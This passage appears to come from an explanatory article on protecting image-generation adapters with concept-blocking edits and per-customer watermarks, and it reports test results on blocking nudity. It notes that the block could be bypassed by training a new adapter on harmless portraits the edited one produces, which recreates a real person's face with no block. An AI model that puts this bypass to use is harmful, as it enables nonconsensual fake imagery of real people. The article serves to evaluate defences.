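The evidence is weaker for portraits, although fake pictures of real people are one of the paper's main concerns. For adapters that depict Donald Trump and a cat, Chen and colleagues blocked "bloody" instead of "nude". They measured only how well the pictures matched the blocked concept, and the score fell slightly, from about 14 to between 11 and 13. They say this measure isn't sensitive to small local changes.

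The block still worked when they combined the edited 3D adapter with one that adjusts how much clothing people wear. The nudity score was 0.08, compared with 0.70 when they used the original 3D adapter in the same combination. Tests with four other adapters are weaker evidence, because those adapters reduced nudity even without the edit. The block also worked when they ran the edited adapter at strengths as low as about 40 percent.

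Ordinary pictures lost little quality. On harmless prompts, the score for how well a picture matched its prompt started at about 25 to 35 and fell by at most 0.56, and sometimes it rose. Editing changed the overall set of pictures less than using different random seeds did in nine of the twelve combinations of adapter and base model. The other three all used the cat adapter.

Someone who holds only the edited file can't recover the original by subtraction, because they don't know what the platform changed. They can still try to remove the block by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues argue that this would damage the adapter's normal function, but they didn't test that claim or try the edited adapter on incompatible base models.

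They acknowledge that someone could generate pictures with the edited adapter and train a new adapter on them. The copier could collect harmless portraits, which the edit allows, and use them to train an adapter for an ordinary base model that can already draw nudity. The new adapter would reproduce the face without the block. This may not take many pictures, since Lv and colleagues trained each of their style adapters on about ten.

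### When proof helps

Marks are most useful to an owner who lets approved customers download an adapter. The owner can't prevent those customers from leaking it, but can embed a different message in each customer's copy. If a copy appears on a public site, its message identifies the customer who received it. This may discourage customers from sharing their copies, and it gives the owner evidence for a takedown request or a lawsuit. The message doesn't show whether the customer leaked the file or someone stole it.

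Marks are less useful to an owner who keeps the adapter on a server. They could help if a thief breaks in and then sells access to the adapter or publishes the file, but they are much less dependable against a competitor who trains a substitute on the model's answers.

Editing an adapter makes casual misuse harder, but withholding the file gives a would-be copier less to work with, so editing adds protection only when the owner wants to share the adapter. Marks can help investigators trace a fake picture to an adapter, but only after someone has made the picture. If a fraudster runs a stolen letter-writing adapter at home, the owner has no file to examine and no service to query. The victims may keep the letters, but a trigger mark doesn't show up in ordinary text.
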